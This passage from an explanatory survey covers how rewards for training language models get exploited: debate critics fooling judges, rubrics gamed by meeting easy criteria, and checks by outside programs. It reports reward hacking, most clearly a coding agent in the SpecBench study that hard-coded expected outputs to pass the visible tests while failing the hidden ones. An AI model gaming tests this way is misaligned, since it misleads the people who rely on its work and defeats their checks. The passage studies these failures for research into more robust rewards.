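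Accuracy can rise even when a critic often fools the judge, because training only needs correct solutions to get more reward on average than wrong ones. If correct solutions won 20% of debates and wrong ones won 5%, the generator would still get more reward for being correct. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls preventing this kind of exploitation an open challenge and proposes using several judges.

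### Does the judge check the objection?

Dividing a solution into small parts isn't enough to help a judge without a critic to find the faulty part. Kenton and colleagues had the generator write short, numbered steps, which the judge checked without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster.

Finding an error is easier than convincing a judge of it. When researchers used true answers to train a critic, it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well, but when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

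Finding a single error is also less conclusive in mathematics than in a bracket string. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. So even after accepting an objection, the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested, without training any of the models, when a critic helps a judge. The judge read a proposed solution and either the generator's defence alone or a debate with a critic, which was free to agree with the solution. The table shows how much the debate changed the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions.

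| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic, treating the objection itself as evidence. There were only five pairings, and the two conditions held or failed together in each, so we can't tell which matters more. Further rounds of argument made no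 measurable difference, so one good objection provided nearly all the benefit.

A critic can also help by supplying information the judge lacks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites an experiment in which debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Debate in that setting resembles giving a judge the missing passages about the cost of a second floor.

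Debate is least likely to help when nobody can locate the error. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that is wrong overall, but even an honest opponent couldn't say which step fails. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes debate rules with proven guarantees for "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those where small mistakes about the parts don't change the overall answer much.

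### Checklists

A *rubric* is a checklist written for a particular prompt. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the response mentions a certain symptom and that it recommends seeing a doctor. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met.

This sum has the same weakness as a spam filter that adds up word weights. A response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains. Suppose a critical criterion has a weight of 5 and ten easy ones have a weight of 1 each. A response that meets only the easy ones scores 67%, while one that meets the critical criterion and four easy ones scores 60%. The paper examines an alternative that groups criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

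The judge can also mark criteria wrongly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge to apply the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, three leading language models checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

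Both judges made similar mistakes. In about a third of them, a criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting only one. Smaller questions might prevent some of these errors. In other cases, the judge accepted a claim that the response only implied, or a related idea in place of the required one.

A better judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the three leading models compared responses using the rubrics, they preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts, but when they judged overall quality without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

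The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. About 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, and less than 9% was on errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer needs is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, responses grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. This evidence is correlational, though, and the judges of overall quality were language models, which have their own biases.

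Researchers have proposed several ways to make checklists harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out some criteria at random during training, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts. Leaving out criteria can make a generator depend less on any one of them, but it can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers.

### One likely error and an outside check

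If an output is correct only when it meets every criterion, a single failure is enough to reject it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, use this to avoid checking a complete list. For an output a and a set of criteria C, the target can be written as

correct(a) = min over c in C of R(a, c)

where R is 1 if the output meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. A critic searches for a criterion that the output fails, and an outside program checks the critic's proposal. If the program confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the generator earns 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed. Unlike the critic in a debate, this one gains nothing from bold text or long objections.

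Wu and colleagues first tested the method on short biographies. The critic named a sentence and a claim in it that was probably false. The program checked that the claim appeared in the sentence, since the critic could otherwise win by inventing a false claim. It then checked the claim against Wikipedia. The table shows average results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks used in training |
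|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic and outside check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic's main advantage over checking every fact was that it needed less than a fifth as many checks. The difference in accuracy was small, and the test covered only 50 people.

Programs have too many possible inputs to test every one, so the critic proposed inputs that might make a program fail, one at a time. Training with the critic raised one base model's average score across several programming benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2, while training on a fixed set of tests raised it to 52.3. Training with the critic ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million and used about 2,000 training problems instead of 22,000.

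The critic has to keep learning. In the biography experiment with a smaller model, a fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, 82.5% compared with 81.7%. But the generator achieved this by writing less, and its average number of correct facts fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8. With a critic that kept learning, that number rose to 21.6. In the programming experiment, the share of the critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a fixed critic but stayed above 39% with a learning one.

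The outside check also has to be reliable. When the researchers replaced its results with random labels, the biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. For programs, the check compared the output with that of a reference solution written by another language model. That solution had passed the original tests, but if it shared a bug with the generator's program, the check would miss the bug. Many qualities, such as good judgment in an essay, have no outside check of this kind.

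### Vetoes for known failures

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator FLUX.2 using two checklists and a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes. The first checklist covered whether an image contained what the prompt requested, and the second covered whether it contained anything unwanted. A separate language model then compared the trained generator's images with those from the original FLUX.2. The trained generator won 50.7% of comparisons when only the reward model was used, 36.6% when only the first checklist was used, and 64.2% when all three were combined.

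The second checklist addresses the lack of penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues found. When the researchers applied it to every prompt, the generator removed harmless background details and the win rate was only 60.5%. The win rate was 64.2% when they applied it only to prompts that called for strict adherence.

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures and found two recurring types. The generator added garbled text, and it made images look like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each. The text detector could work from a single image, while the style detector compared the image with one the original generator made from the same prompt.

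The researchers used these detectors as a veto. If a detector found a failure, the image lost any positive reward from the preference model. Passing the detectors added no reward, so the generator couldn't raise its score by satisfying them more than it needed to avoid the veto. This version won 63.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.6% when passing the detectors earned a separate reward.

Still, the generator with the veto did no better overall than the one without detectors, which had a win rate of 64.2%. The veto generator had fewer problems with text but lost some strengths in composition. Averaging the weights of the two trained generators worked best, with a win rate of 66.0%, and raised FLUX.2's rating from 1,133 to 1,202 in blind human comparisons on a public leaderboard. These results come from one training run per setting, and nobody audited the first checklist's questions. Such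 detectors also cover only failures that someone has already noticed.

### Tests of separate features

A software test checks something small about a program, and its result is very reliable because a computer can run it. A set of tests is a judge whose feature map maps each program to the list of tests it passes. All programs that pass every test fall into one equivalence class, however they work inside.

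Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much this hides. They gave coding agents (language models that write, run and revise programs) 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see a description of the whole system and a set of tests, each of which covered one feature. A hidden set of tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The researchers define the gap as

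gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model in the study could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. With one agent, Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 percentage points. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one. The newest models tested date from the first half of 2026, so current ones may do better.

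Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so some small programs had large gaps too.

Ordinary bugs can also produce a gap, though Zhao and colleagues treat all of it as reward hacking. If each feature works in 90% of cases and failures are independent, a test that combines three features will pass 73% of the time. The researchers found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written separate code for each feature without a shared design. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables.

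The clearest exploit involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. One agent used an existing compiler to work out the expected results of the visible tests, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because its visible score was higher.

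Adding combined tests to the visible set helped on some tasks but not others. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, probably because the agents could already write the shared code but had no reason to. On the C compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points as the agents struggled to meet conflicting demands.
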